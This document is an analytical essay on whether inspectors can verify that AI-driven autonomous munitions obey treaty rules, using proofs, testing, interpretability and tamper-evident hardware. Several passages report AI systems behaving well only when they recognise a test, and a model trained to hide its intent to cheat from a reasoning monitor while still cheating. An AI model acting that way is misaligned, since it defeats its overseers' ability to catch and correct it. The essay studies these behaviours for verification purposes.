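The bound also holds only for conditions like those in the test. If all 1.5 million simulated aircraft encounters had passed without a failure, they would have limited the failure rate to 2 in a million for encounters that resembled the simulated ones. Testing on thirty thousand summer scenes gives little evidence about performance in snow, and an enemy who uses decoys will choose the scenes that the testers left out.

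Results from the NNV3 mode that combines proof and sampling need the same caution. For an object detector, the tool drew 9,230 random variations for each property. It then calculated a set that, with 99.9 per cent confidence, would contain the outputs of at least 99.9 per cent of further variations. By the argument above, about 6,900 plain tests with no failures would support the same two percentages, so the guarantee is statistical even though the tool reports its verdict in the same form as a proof. Tumlin and colleagues say that the guarantee covers inputs drawn from the same distribution, so a host that wanted to cheat would hide the bad behaviour in inputs that random sampling almost never draws.

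### Tests that the host wants to pass

The calculation assumes that the weapon behaves the same way in a test as in a war. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the standard example of that assumption failing badly. Their engine software used the steering angle, speed, running time and air pressure to recognise an official emissions test. During a test, the cars kept their nitrogen oxides within the legal limit. On the road, the software cleaned the exhaust less, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the American limit. The cars could have passed 30,000 laboratory tests without a failure, and the formula would then have given an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 for the rate of excess emissions, which occurred on almost every journey.

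Road tests exposed the deception. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, drove diesel cars around California with portable instruments on board. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed laboratory tests on rollers. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulators found that the update had made little difference. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, when American regulators were refusing to approve its new models.

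A munition's owner has the same incentive to pass, and the munition could detect a test more easily than a car can, because its network receives the position and the time. If the owner trained it to wait for approval only at the test range, it would pass every test there. Someone with the source code could read the Volkswagen routine, but in an end-to-end network the equivalent would be spread across the weights.

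Inspectors can make this kind of cheating harder. They can pick munitions from a depot at random, write their own test scenes, and feed in false positions and dates so that the computer receives the inputs it would get in a real war. But they can't do the equivalent of the drive around California, because that would mean testing the munitions in battle. The closest substitute is to check attacks afterwards, as Gubrud and Altmann propose.

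### Reading the internal activity

If a network distinguishes a test from real use, the distinction must affect its internal activity somewhere. Interpretability researchers try to find such signals, and Anthropic did so in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 language model that often recognised when it was being tested. When the researchers suppressed the activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more often, so its good behaviour had partly depended on noticing the test. An inspector who could have suppressed test recognition in Volkswagen's cars would have caught their emissions cheating in the laboratory. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes Anthropic's work as an influence on his team, which now judges its methods by how well they perform on measurable safety tasks with current models.

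Inspectors could try a similar test on the munition to check the part of R3 that forbids attacks on people. They would show the network a thousand scenes with a person near the vehicle and a thousand without, record the activity of a middle layer, and train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier succeeds, that layer carries information about whether a person is present. They would then alter that part of the activity and see whether the attack score changes. If it doesn't, the network detects people but doesn't use that information in its attack score, which would be worrying. A change would be encouraging, but only for scenes like the two thousand tested.

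Anthropic has trained its language model Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text, and has found internal content that never appears in the model's output. It presents this work as a way to detect unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning. But a trained model produces the translation, so an inspector would need separate evidence that it was accurate.

This falls well short of the evidence Fujimoto and Benz ask for, which every expert would accept as they would a neutron count. Anthropic also studies models that it trained itself and wants to understand, whereas an arms inspector would be studying a network whose owner may have trained it to mislead inspectors.

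Training can make a model's written reasoning misleading, although it looks like a simpler source of evidence. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a headquarters that used one to choose targets could keep the text for inspectors. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at the AI company OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat. The model learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning and often went on cheating. A host could train a model this way on purpose to make its logs look better.

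Theoretical work also shows that some planted behaviour can go undetected even by a tester with full access to the network, and better tools may not remove this limit.

### Does an inspector need certainty?

Defenders of direct verification can accept all this and reply that no arms inspector has ever had certainty, and that a treaty needs only a good enough chance of catching a violation that matters.

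Suppose a state owns 20,000 munitions and secretly alters half of them. Inspectors choose munitions at random, and their methods detect an altered one only one time in ten. Each inspection then has a 5 per cent chance of exposing the state, and 60 inspections have a chance of

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

A method that usually fails could still give a 95 per cent chance of detection over 60 inspections. Those inspections would almost certainly miss a single altered munition, but Nitze's standard allows for that.

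I think this reply is right about the standard but too optimistic about the numbers. The calculation treats each inspection as an independent chance to detect cheating, which is reasonable for missiles hidden in different places. But the 10,000 altered munitions all contain the same file. If inspectors miss the hidden behaviour in the first copy, they will probably miss it in the sixtieth for the same reason. Using new scenes at every inspection helps, because each one might trigger the behaviour, but it won't help much if the host has tied the behaviour to a condition nobody would think to try.

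Inspectors would do better to combine different kinds of evidence. A proof covers every input in a small region, tests sample a much wider range sparsely, and an examination of internal activity may reveal a signal that no test set off. If each method independently missed half of all violations, the three together would miss one in eight. They wouldn't be fully independent, since a host that knew the methods would look for behaviour that escapes all of them. But the host would still have to evade each one without knowing exactly which scenes the inspectors would use, and then keep its wartime attack records consistent with the result. A government might well decide that the risk of exposure was too high.

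The inspectors would need the weights for the proofs and the internal examination, and a host state may refuse to hand them over. The inspectors would also have to repeat the work whenever the host retrained the network. Repeating a proof is easy when it takes seconds or minutes, but they wouldn't have to repeat a gate's proof after retraining.

For R1, R2 and R4, an inspector who has a choice should still prefer the gate. But for R3, all three designs rely on a trained network to recognise the target, so inspectors who want evidence about target recognition before the munition is used will have to get it from the network.

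## Can the rules be written so that a machine can be checked against them?

Before anyone can prove or test that a munition complies with a rule, someone has to write the rule so precisely that every possible attack clearly complies with it or violates it. The four positions first divide over whether this can be done. People who trust a release gate are thinking mostly of rules about time and location, which are easy to write this precisely, while people who want evidence from the network itself are thinking of rules about vehicles and people, which are not easy to write this way. Advocates of explicit targeting rules can write the rule for a vehicle but need a network to apply it.

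The table uses the symbols from the release gate's specification, such as A for the authorised area and N for the number of authorised attacks. The symbol v stands for the vehicle.

| Rule | Specification | What supplies the values |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | attack → inside(p, A) and t₀ ≤ t ≤ t₁ | Navigation receiver and clock |
| R2 | attack → c < N | A counter, or single-use approvals from the console |
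| R3 | attack(v) → listed_type(v) and not person(v) | A trained network |
| R4 | attack(v) → someone has sent a valid approval that names v | The operator's key; position or camera to match v to the approval |
| R5 | x(t) = x(0) for every mission parameter x | The munition's memory |

All five fit on a line, but each leaves something for the drafters of a treaty to define.

### Place, time and number

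The readings behind R1 can be wrong, but a proof can allow for a limited error. Suppose the navigation receiver is never off by more than 30 metres. The designer shrinks the ten-by-six-kilometre rectangle by 30 metres on every side, and the gate compares the reading with the smaller rectangle. If the reading is inside the smaller rectangle, the munition must be inside the original one. The army gives up 1.6 per cent of the area, but the theorem now covers the munition's true position as well as the receiver's reading. The theorem still depends on the 30-metre assumption, which a false satellite signal would break.

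In *NeuroStrata*, Zheng and colleagues similarly layer their specifications for self-driving vehicles. A high-level rule keeps the vehicle within its route, and a low-level rule requires the combined sensors to be accurate to within 0.1 metres. Without the low-level rule, the high-level rule would constrain only the vehicle's position on its internal map, which could differ from its actual position.

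The treaty would have to limit the size of the area, because a gate would enforce a rectangle covering a whole country just as reliably as one of 60 square kilometres. An inspector could check the commander's order against a maximum of, say, 100 square kilometres and two hours, but not against a requirement for "appropriate" limits. The gate could also reject any mission that exceeded the maximum. Drafters would also have to decide what must stay inside the area. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS would limit the "operation" of a system to a defined perimeter. A munition that circles outside the rectangle and dives into it complies with R1 but arguably violates the draft.

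R2 needs a definition of an attack. If each arming of a detonator is one attack, a gate can count them. Defining which weapons share the limit is harder because, as Sari noted on EJIL: Talk!, the components of a system can change. If the limit applied to each "system", an army could describe its six munitions as three systems instead of one and get three times as many attacks. R2 therefore applies the limit to each mission, which begins with one commander's signed order.

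### Launchers, buses and people

For R3, the Red Cross has proposed two clauses that would work very differently as specifications.

One proposed rule would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". Under the law of war, an object can be a lawful target because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank qualifies by nature, a bridge on a supply route may qualify by location, and a bus qualifies by use while it carries troops.

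Inspectors can test whether a classifier identifies vehicle types correctly, because a vehicle's type doesn't change during the weapon's flight and most of the evidence for it is visible from outside. They can collect thousands of pictures of launchers and lorries, have experts label them, and count the classifier's mistakes. They can't do this for "this bus is carrying troops", because two identical pictures of the same bus could need the label "yes" one day and "no" the next. The answer would have to come from intelligence reports, and inspectors would then be checking an intelligence service instead of a weapon.

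The "by nature" criterion also has flaws. A launcher in a museum, or one whose crew has just surrendered, still looks like a launcher. States would also argue over whether military lorries count, so the treaty would need a list of the types that do.

The other clause would ban weapons that a person can trigger or whose target profile represents people. If a munition has explicit targeting rules, an inspector can check the target profile by reading the list. An end-to-end network has no list to read. The part about triggers concerns cause and effect, and one way to make it precise is to require that adding a person to a scene never turns "hold" into "attack":

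attack(scene with the person) → attack(same scene without the person)

Inspectors can test this on any design, including an end-to-end network, with pairs of pictures that differ only in the person.

The clause does little to protect a bystander. If the munition would have attacked the launcher with nobody nearby, the clause still allows the attack when someone is standing beside it, because the person didn't trigger the attack. A gate that holds fire whenever a person is present would protect the bystander, but it would also forbid an attack on any launcher with a crew, which armies are unlikely to accept. They might accept a narrower condition, such as "a person is visible outside a vehicle within 50 metres of the target", but the software would then have to estimate distance as well.

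A ban on targeting people is stricter than a rule that allows attacks on soldiers, but it would be easier to write and to check. A weapon that may attack soldiers has to tell them from civilians and recognise when a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender. Surrender is an intention, and an infrared image taken at dusk may show it only as two raised arms. If the weapon may never target a person, its software doesn't have to make any of these judgements.

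### Approval and judgement

R4 is easy to specify if approval means a message with a valid code. "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" is harder to specify because what is appropriate depends on circumstances the draft doesn't list.

Engineers can still write precise specifications for parts of the phrase. The draft's measures for human control include limits on each operation, fixed mission parameters and deactivation, and R1, R2, R3 and R5 already cover most of these. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the expert group during its final week, also lists oversight by a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess legal obligations and ethical considerations. That assessment happens in a person's head, but a designer could specify something that tends to accompany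 judgement. For example, the gate might reject any approval that arrives less than 20 seconds after the picture appeared, or an operator's eleventh approval in an hour. Inspectors could check both limits, but an operator could meet them without exercising any judgement.

States may not agree on a common standard to specify. A week after the expert group adopted its report, Russia's delegation argued that states should decide for themselves the forms and methods of human control, according to a United Nations transcript. If they did, inspectors could compare each state's weapons only with that state's own rules.

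### What counts as a parameter

The equation for R5 is easy to prove if the munition's software can't write to the relevant memory. Deciding what belongs on the list of parameters is harder. The area, the period and the target types obviously do. The threshold of 0.9 for "launcher" ought to as well, because software that lowered it to 0.5 would add crane lorries to the targets without changing the target list. But the camera's exposure setting also affects the scores slightly, and the munition has to adjust it as the light fades. Most governments probably wouldn't count the flight route as a parameter. Another United Nations transcript records Türkiye's reading of the clause, which names navigation and self-protection as functions that a system may perform by itself within authorised parameters.

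A rule against "material" changes needs a way to measure change as well as a list. If drafters defined a material change in search area as one of more than 5 per cent, a munition could enlarge its area by 4 per cent twenty times, more than doubling it (1.04²⁰ ≈ 2.19), without breaking the rule. Drafters could prevent this by comparing each new value with the one at launch, but a rule that banned all changes would need no threshold.

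### A correct proof and ten attacks

Suppose the drafters settle on the rule about people within 50 metres, and the designers add a line to the release gate. They prove that the gate never fires when the predicate "person present" is true. The predicate's value comes from a classifier that misses 2 per cent of people. Over a war, the army sends its munitions into 500 encounters in which someone is standing near the target and every other condition for an attack holds. The expected number of attacks is

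500 × 0.02 = 10

In about ten encounters, the classifier detects nobody and the gate fires. The chance of getting through all 500 encounters without such an attack is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 24,000. The proof is still correct, because the predicate was false in each of those cases.

A neurosymbolic munition with the rule "attack if launcher(v) and not person_present" would do no better with the same classifier, because no logic applied after the classifier can detect a person it missed. An end-to-end network that was equally good at detecting people would also make about ten such attacks, or more if it sometimes detected a person and attacked anyway.

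Designs that isolate the classifier still have an advantage, which is that inspectors can test it alone. They need only labelled pictures, without simulated approvals, clocks or missions. If the classifier misses 60 people in 3,000 pictures, the true rate is probably between 1.5 and 2.6 per cent. The proof then turns that figure into a limit on the whole munition. Since the gate fires near a person only if the classifier has missed them,

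P(attack, given a person is present) ≤ P(miss, given a person is present)

This holds whatever the targeting network does, and the army can retrain that network without changing the figure. With an end-to-end design, inspectors would have to test complete decisions to attack and repeat the tests after each retraining.

The limit depends on what counts as one encounter, however. The camera takes 30 pictures a second. If a single clear picture is enough for the gate, the targeting network can keep requesting an attack until it gets one. In ten seconds it has 300 chances, and if misses in different pictures were independent, the probability of at least one would be

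1 − 0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.998

A classifier that correctly classified 98 per cent of pictures with people in them would then protect almost nobody. The gate should instead block the attack for the rest of the approach once any picture shows a person. Taking more pictures then helps. If errors were independent, two pictures would both miss a person only 0.04 per cent of the time, but the real rate would be higher because someone under a tarpaulin is hidden in both. Inspectors should therefore measure how often the gate misses a person over a whole approach, after applying its rule for combining pictures.

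A treaty could also set a maximum miss rate. The ICRC wants the draft to keep its requirement that a system's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets be "adequately predictable and reliable". A maximum miss rate on an agreed set of test scenes would give "adequately" a measurable meaning. Governments would then have to agree in public on how many people in a thousand a weapon may fail to detect, which may be one reason to expect them to leave "adequately" undefined.

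### Carrying perception error through a proof

An average error rate can hide a much higher rate in some conditions. Suppose the classifier misses 0.5 per cent of people by day and 8 per cent at dusk, and four-fifths of the test pictures were taken by day and the rest at dusk. The average is 2 per cent, as before. But an army that attacked only at dusk would expect 40 bad attacks in 500 encounters instead of the ten implied by the average.

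One remedy is to split the proof by scenario and by component. Zheng and colleagues, in their agenda for assuring vehicles that contain large AI models, recommend giving each component a contract that lists assumptions about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. A proof about the whole vehicle then has to show that each component's guarantees satisfy the next one's assumptions. The classifier's contract might guarantee a miss rate of at most 0.5 per cent by day, with no guarantee at dusk.

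Zheng and colleagues also argue that a perception component should accompany a label such as "pedestrian" with the evidence for it, the place and period for which it is valid, an estimate of uncertainty, and the conditions in which it is reliable. When those conditions don't hold, the component should output "unknown". A gate that fires only on a definite "no person" would then hold fire at dusk, and most of the 40 attacks wouldn't happen. The army would lose its evening missions, and the safeguard would work only if the munition could detect that conditions had changed. That is easy when the change is darkness, but hard when it is an unfamiliar kind of camouflage.

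Researchers have worked out much of the method on an aircraft that taxis by camera. A neural network estimates from each picture how far the aircraft is from the centre line and the angle between its nose and that line, and the aircraft steers using those two numbers. Proving that it steers safely is hard because nobody can write down every way a runway might look. In 2021 Sydney Katz and colleagues at Stanford University trained a second network to generate runway pictures from the aircraft's position and joined it to the first. A verifier could then treat the pair as one function whose inputs are a few numbers instead of thousands of pixels. The guarantee covers only pictures that the generator can produce.

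In 2023 Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues used a different method on TaxiNet, a Boeing neural network for taxiing aircraft. They replaced the camera and the network with a table of error probabilities measured on test pictures, so that a model checker could calculate the probability that the aircraft would leave the runway. This probability covers the whole system, which is close to what an arms inspector would want.

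For the munition, such a table would have to record how errors depend on one another. Suppose the classifier looks for people twice, at two kilometres and at 500 metres, and misses 30 per cent of them on the first look and 2 per cent on the second. If the errors were independent, it would miss 0.6 per cent of people both times. But people who are hard to see from far away tend to be hard to see from close up too. If the second look misses 5 per cent of the people missed by the first, the classifier misses 1.5 per cent both times. A table that listed only the error rate for each look, and treated the errors as independent, would therefore put the risk of missing someone twice at less than half its true value.

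Some research replaces the table with conformal prediction, a technique that puts a statistical bound on the size of the error without assuming anything about how the network works. For the 50-metre rule, inspectors would run the network on 199 scenes in which they knew the true distance between the person and the target, and sort the errors by size. If the 190th smallest is 12 metres, the error in the next scene will be at most 12 metres with a probability of at least 190/200, or 95 per cent. The gate can then require an estimated distance of at least 62 metres, using a measured margin where the shrunken rectangle used an assumed one.

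A margin wide enough for estimating distances from two kilometres away would be wider than necessary at 500 metres, where the estimates are easier to make. Zheng and colleagues point to recent work that calculates a separate bound for each state of the vehicle and includes these bounds in the contract between the network and the logic.

A guarantee that covers a whole flight needs more test scenes. If the gate relies on 20 distance estimates and all of them must be within the margin with 95 per cent probability, the safe method is to allow each one a failure rate of 0.25 per cent. That takes at least 399 test scenes, instead of 19 for a single estimate. The test is still small, but like any bound from testing, the guarantee holds only for scenes like those in the test. An enemy with decoys would try to deceive the munition, a problem that an aircraft landing on a runway doesn't face.

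### Weighing harm against advantage

None of this research helps with proportionality, the rule that forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. As a specification it might read

H ≤ k × M

where H is the expected harm, M is the expected advantage and k is the rate at which one may outweigh the other. Software could estimate H, badly, from the number of people near the target. M depends on the commander's plan. Destroying the launcher at 20:47 might save several aircraft that are due at 21:00. If headquarters has called off the raid, it might achieve very little, and the camera picture would be the same in both cases. As for k, the law uses the word "excessive", and governments have never agreed on a number.

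Even an agreed formula might be fragile. Nallur describes a robot that used numbers to score the predicted results of its actions, counting harm to a person as much worse than harm to itself. A typo in those numbers could have reversed its priorities without causing an error that a computer would report.

A machine can more plausibly check a limit that a human has derived from the judgement. Before launch, the commander weighs harm against advantage and sets a limit, such as no attack when anyone is visible within 50 metres, which the gate then enforces. This fits the December draft, which calls for a human to assess the legal obligations. An inspector could confirm that the munition respects the limit, but not whether the commander chose it well.

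### Should drafters follow the tools?

Defenders of inspection can reply that the rules are not yet fixed, and that treaty drafters have often chosen limits to suit the means of checking them. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of long-range missile launchers largely because satellites could count them. Drafters of an autonomous weapons treaty could do something similar without better technology by writing "never" instead of "not materially", setting a maximum area, and attaching a list of target types.

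The same agreement also shows the danger of including only rules that can be checked. It didn't limit warheads, which satellites couldn't count, and both sides then put several warheads on each missile. A treaty with only R1, R2, R4 and R5 would allow a munition to hit a school bus at 20:50, inside the rectangle, on its first attack and with a valid approval. The owner could cite a successful inspection in its defence. The rules that would forbid the attack depend on perception and judgement, so a drafter who wanted every clause to be checkable would be tempted to leave them out.

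The difficulty of specifying rules doesn't explain what governments have left out so far, although the temptation to drop the hard ones is real. The restriction to military objectives by nature was among the easier protections to specify, but governments dropped it from the text. They also left out a ban on targeting people, which would remove several of the hardest predicates. Proportionality, which nobody knows how to specify, was in the December draft. The ICRC considers that the two omissions significantly undermine the text. Human Rights Watch also wants a ban on systems that target people but was willing to leave it for later negotiations. Jurist reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots criticised the November mandate for delaying such a ban.

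A treaty can contain both kinds of rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans every toxic chemical that a state intends to use as a weapon, and intentions are as hard to inspect as judgement. But its annexes also list particular chemicals that states must declare and inspectors can measure. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise keep the general duties of the law of war and add an annex with limits on areas, times, target types and miss rates. Inspectors would check compliance with the annex, and investigators could apply the general duties after an attack. Because a state could pass every inspection and still break the treaty, inspectors would have to specify in their reports which rules they had checked.

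## Is the inspected software the software that will be used?

An inspection report describes the file that was in a munition when the inspectors came, but the treaty limits what the munition does in an attack, perhaps two years later. Altmann points out that an army could upload a different version soon after the inspectors leave. A technician with a laptop can do this in five minutes. This is the strongest objection to advance inspection because it holds even if the drafters wrote R1 to R5 perfectly and the proof of the release gate is sound.

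At five minutes per munition, a host with 100 technicians could change the software on 10,000 munitions in a little over eight hours. That is very little time for the detection and response that Nitze's test requires.

Earlier treaties faced a similar problem with hardware, because the owner of a permitted weapon could sometimes turn it into a banned one or hide a banned one inside it.

### Bombers, canisters and launchers

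SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, limited heavy bombers. The Soviet Union also had tankers of the same type as its Myasishchev bomber. The treaty exempted such aircraft only if they had "functionally related observable differences" (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1979, available from the Federation of American Scientists). These were features visible to satellites that showed whether an aircraft could do a bomber's job. New paint would not have counted, because a repainted aircraft can still drop bombs.

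The Soviet Union had to give 31 tankers such differences within six months of the treaty taking effect. Neither country ratified it, so the six months never began, though both honoured its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

SALT II also had a rule that would suit software well. If one cruise missile had flown more than 600 kilometres in a test, every missile of that type counted as long-range, unless the shorter-range version looked different from outside. Under a similar rule for munitions, one observed attack without an operator would make every munition of that type count as autonomous, whatever software the others contained. To exempt some of them, an army would have to build in a visible difference. A new version of the software could not qualify, though a release gate in its own sealed box might.

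The INF Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which had a longer range. Both missiles travelled in sealed canisters of similar size and weight, and the Americans feared that an SS-25 canister might contain an SS-20. The missiles themselves were less alike than Fujimoto and Benz suggest when they call them "externally identical". The State Department's report to the Senate, in the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), describes only their first stages as outwardly similar. FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from an official history, adds that the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 three.

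The SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons. According to FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, inspectors measured both missiles at Soviet bases in the summer of 1989 to establish a benchmark, then measured each canister from outside at later inspections. If a reading was not within 50 per cent of the benchmark, the hosts had to open the canister. The inspectors could also have one randomly chosen canister opened whatever the readings were. An SS-20 carrying a single warhead might have passed the neutron test, but anyone looking into the canister would have seen that the missile had only two stages.

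The two sides still argued about the procedures. American inspectors lived beside the factory at Votkinsk, which had assembled both missiles, and monitored what left it. In March 1990, when the Soviets wanted a missile to leave without a scan, the Americans asked them to open its canister. The Moscow Times (2015) published an inspector's account of shining flashlights along the missile and seeing the three stages of an SS-25. Even then, the Soviets had to repeat their demand that it leave unscanned. But by the end of May 1991, both countries had eliminated all the missiles they had declared under the treaty. Later treaties kept the neutron detectors, according to Sandia Lab News.

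The dispute over Aegis Ashore, an American missile defence system with sites in Romania and Poland, was partly about software. Its Mk-41 launcher is of a type that also fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships, and the INF Treaty banned launching such missiles from land. Russia complained for years that the sites violated the treaty. In December 2017 the State Department answered that the sites lacked the software, fire control hardware and support equipment to launch Tomahawk. According to FAS's *Sunday's US Missile Launch, Explained*, the American legal case is sound, because a launcher broke the treaty only if it had actually launched a banned missile from land. But Russia couldn't check whether the sites lacked the software and equipment, and had to rely on an American promise.

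The INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later, the United States launched a Tomahawk cruise missile from a Mk-41 launcher on a Californian island, according to *US Conducts Post-INF Ground-Launched Missile Test* (Dahlgren, 2019). *U.S. Tests First Ground-Launched Cruise Missile Since INF Withdrawal* (Washington Free Beacon) reports that the Pentagon said the tested system differed from the one in Romania.

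In January 2022 the United States offered to discuss ways to confirm that there were no Tomahawks at the two sites, in return for similar access to two Russian bases (Arms Control Association, *Russia, U.S., NATO Security Proposals*, 2022). The offer covered missiles, which inspectors can see, but not the software. Russia replied that it could consider such checks, but only as part of a package that included an end to NATO's expansion (Russian Foreign Ministry, *Press release on submitting a written reaction to the US response*, 2022). A week later Russia invaded Ukraine, and the checks never took place.

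A treaty that used the CCW expert group's capability test would lead to more disputes like this one, because an army couldn't defend a munition by pointing out that it had never attacked without an operator.

New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, let the United States and Russia stop counting a launcher or bomber after converting it so that it could no longer use nuclear weapons. The United States converted 56 launch tubes on its submarines and 41 B-52H bombers. In February 2018 Russia said it could not confirm that the conversions had worked as the treaty required, and objected that the Americans could reverse them. The United States replied that it had followed the treaty's procedures. The two governments had not announced a settlement when Russia suspended its participation in 2023, mainly because of the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

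Of the four cases, the neutron measurements worked best, because inspectors could make the measurements themselves and nobody could change a missile's stages overnight. Software lacks both advantages. According to VOA, experts expected the world to notice if the United States turned Aegis Ashore into an offensive system, but nobody outside a depot would notice a new file in a munition. A government that doubts the conversion of a submarine's launch tube is also unlikely to accept a promise about a file.

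### Making a change visible

Engineers can make software more like hardware by making it harder to change without detection. The simplest tool is the cryptographic hash. Mittelsteadt proposes that inspectors hash an approved program, either the whole system or one open zone, and keep the result. On a later visit, they hash the program again and compare the results to see whether it has changed.

This works only if the second hash is calculated from the software now installed. If inspectors rely on the munition's own computer for the hash, altered software can return the old value from memory. They can prevent this by supplying a new random number that must be hashed with the file. The altered software would then need a copy of the approved file, so inspectors can try to leave no room for one. If the memory holds 64 megabytes and the approved file takes up 40, they fill the other 24 with random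 data and request a hash of all 64. But a host could make room by compressing the approved file or secretly fitting a larger chip. It is safer for inspectors to bypass the munition's computer and connect their own reader to the memory chip.

Mittelsteadt also imagines a device that hashes the code from time to time and broadcasts the result. An army is unlikely to accept a transmitter on a weapon it is trying to hide.

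A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since the inspection, but not that it is the program the inspectors read. People read source code, while the processor runs a file of instructions that a compiler has produced from it. A *reproducible build* connects the two:

1. The host hands over the source code and names the exact compiler and settings.
2. The inspectors compile the code on their own computer. The build must keep out anything that varies, such as the date or the name of a folder.
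3. They hash the result and compare it with the hash of the file in the munition.

If the hashes match, the munition contains the program the inspectors read, unless the compiler has inserted something. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in 1984 that a compiler can do this without leaving any trace in the source code. A proof that extends to the compiled file, as seL4's does on some processors, avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the compiler.

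Inspectors cannot rebuild a trained network from source code. They could repeat the training, but even with the same data they would probably get slightly different weights, because chips working in parallel add numbers in a varying order and round each sum. Inspectors would therefore have to test and hash the weights they were given.

Many computers also contain a security chip that can report what software the machine is running. Engineers call this *attestation*. When the power comes on, a short program in permanent memory hashes the next program before starting it, and that program does the same for the one after it. The chip chains these hashes into a single value r, much like the chained attack records. A program that starts later can add to r but can't erase what came before. The inspector sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with r, using a key that is supposed to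 never leave the chip. If r has the expected value, the munition started with the approved software.

Attestation works well for a company checking whether a thief or hacker has altered a laptop. Under a treaty, however, the suspected cheater owns the device, may have made its chip, and can work on it in a laboratory for years. In 2025, academic researchers extracted signing keys from Intel server processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. A defence ministry that did the same could make altered munitions produce valid attestation reports.

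For a program as small as a release gate, sealed read-only memory is cruder and probably better. The manufacturer writes the gate's code into a chip that nobody can rewrite. Inspectors read the chip, check the hash, and seal the circuit board together with the line to the detonator. To change the code, the host has to replace the chip, which means breaking the seal. The commander's rectangle and deadline can't go into the read-only memory because they change with every mission, but the code can reject any rectangle larger than the treaty allows.

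American laboratories developed a suitable seal for missile inspections, a patch of clear plastic containing tiny reflective crystals. Inspectors photograph it under light from several angles, and the random arrangement of the crystals would be extremely hard to copy. Many ordinary seals are much weaker. In the 1990s, Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory studied 94 kinds of seal and found quick, cheap ways to defeat all of them.

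Even an imperfect seal slows tampering. If opening a munition, replacing the board and forging the seal takes two hours instead of five minutes, the 100 technicians need five working weeks (200 hours each) to alter all 10,000 munitions. During that time, an inspection, a spy or an unhappy technician has some chance of exposing the work.

Mittelsteadt also suggests a sensor that learns the normal pattern of radiation from the munition's electronics and reports any change. In DARPA-funded research, a nearly identical method detected malware more than 99 per cent of the time. However, ageing circuits and nearby radar jammers also alter the pattern, and a munition in storage is switched off, so it emits nothing to measure.

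### How many munitions to open

Inspectors don't have to open every munition. Suppose the host has altered 5 per cent of a large fleet. A munition chosen at random is unaltered with probability 0.95, so the chance that n of them are all unaltered is 0.95ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered munition, the inspectors need

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

They therefore have to inspect 59 munitions, whether the fleet has 10,000 or a million. The required number hardly depends on the fleet's size when the fleet is large.

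| Share of the fleet altered | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Small violations are expensive to find, but they are also the ones that matter least under Nitze's test.

The calculation is more reliable here than for behaviour hidden in a neural network, because an altered file has a different hash even if inspectors would never have triggered its bad behaviour.

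The INF Treaty also used random sampling. At Votkinsk, inspectors could open up to eight canisters a year. If the Soviet Union had hidden SS-20s in 5 per cent of the canisters, inspectors who opened eight would have had only a 34 per cent chance of finding one. But they could also weigh, measure and scan railcars large enough to carry a banned missile.

The odds hold only if the host can't restore the approved file before the inspectors arrive. The INF Treaty gave the host up to nine hours to bring inspectors to the site of a short-notice inspection. In that time, the 100 technicians could reload the approved file on all 10,000 munitions, but they could replace only about 400 sealed boards at two hours each. An altered fleet could therefore pass an INF-style inspection if its rules were in ordinary memory, but probably not if they were in sealed boards.

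But sampling can't detect a host that keeps the approved software in every munition until just before a war and then replaces it. In that case, the seals help only by slowing the replacement.

### What has to stay frozen

The main difficulty is that the army needs to change the frozen part of the software. Its size is a lesser problem, because hashing a billion weights gives a code as short as hashing a 400-line program.

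| Design | What must stay as inspected | What the army can change |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | All the weights and the code that runs them | Only parts that can't affect an attack, such as battery management |
| Neurosymbolic | Rules, thresholds, the interpreter and the perception networks | Steering and other parts that can't affect the decision or reach the detonator |
| Rule-constrained | The gate, its trusted inputs and the line to the detonator | The entire decision-maker, including its networks |

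In Ukraine, both sides keep changing their drones to cope with the other's jamming, decoys and camouflage. The pace varies by type of drone, but manufacturers and soldiers usually describe weeks or a few months between software changes. An update every three weeks means about 17 versions a year. At that rate, if inspectors needed 30 days to test a network, every version they approved would already be out of date, because an army at war would not wait for their approval before updating.

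This problem is worst for an end-to-end munition. Retraining the network to recognise a new kind of camouflage can change all its weights, including the ones that make it wait for approval, so inspectors have to retest everything. In a neurosymbolic munition, the attack rule can stay the same for years while the army retrains the network that supplies "launcher". Inspectors then have to retest only that network, and only for R3. With a gate, the army can retrain or replace the decision-maker every week without affecting the evidence on R1, R2, R4 and R5.

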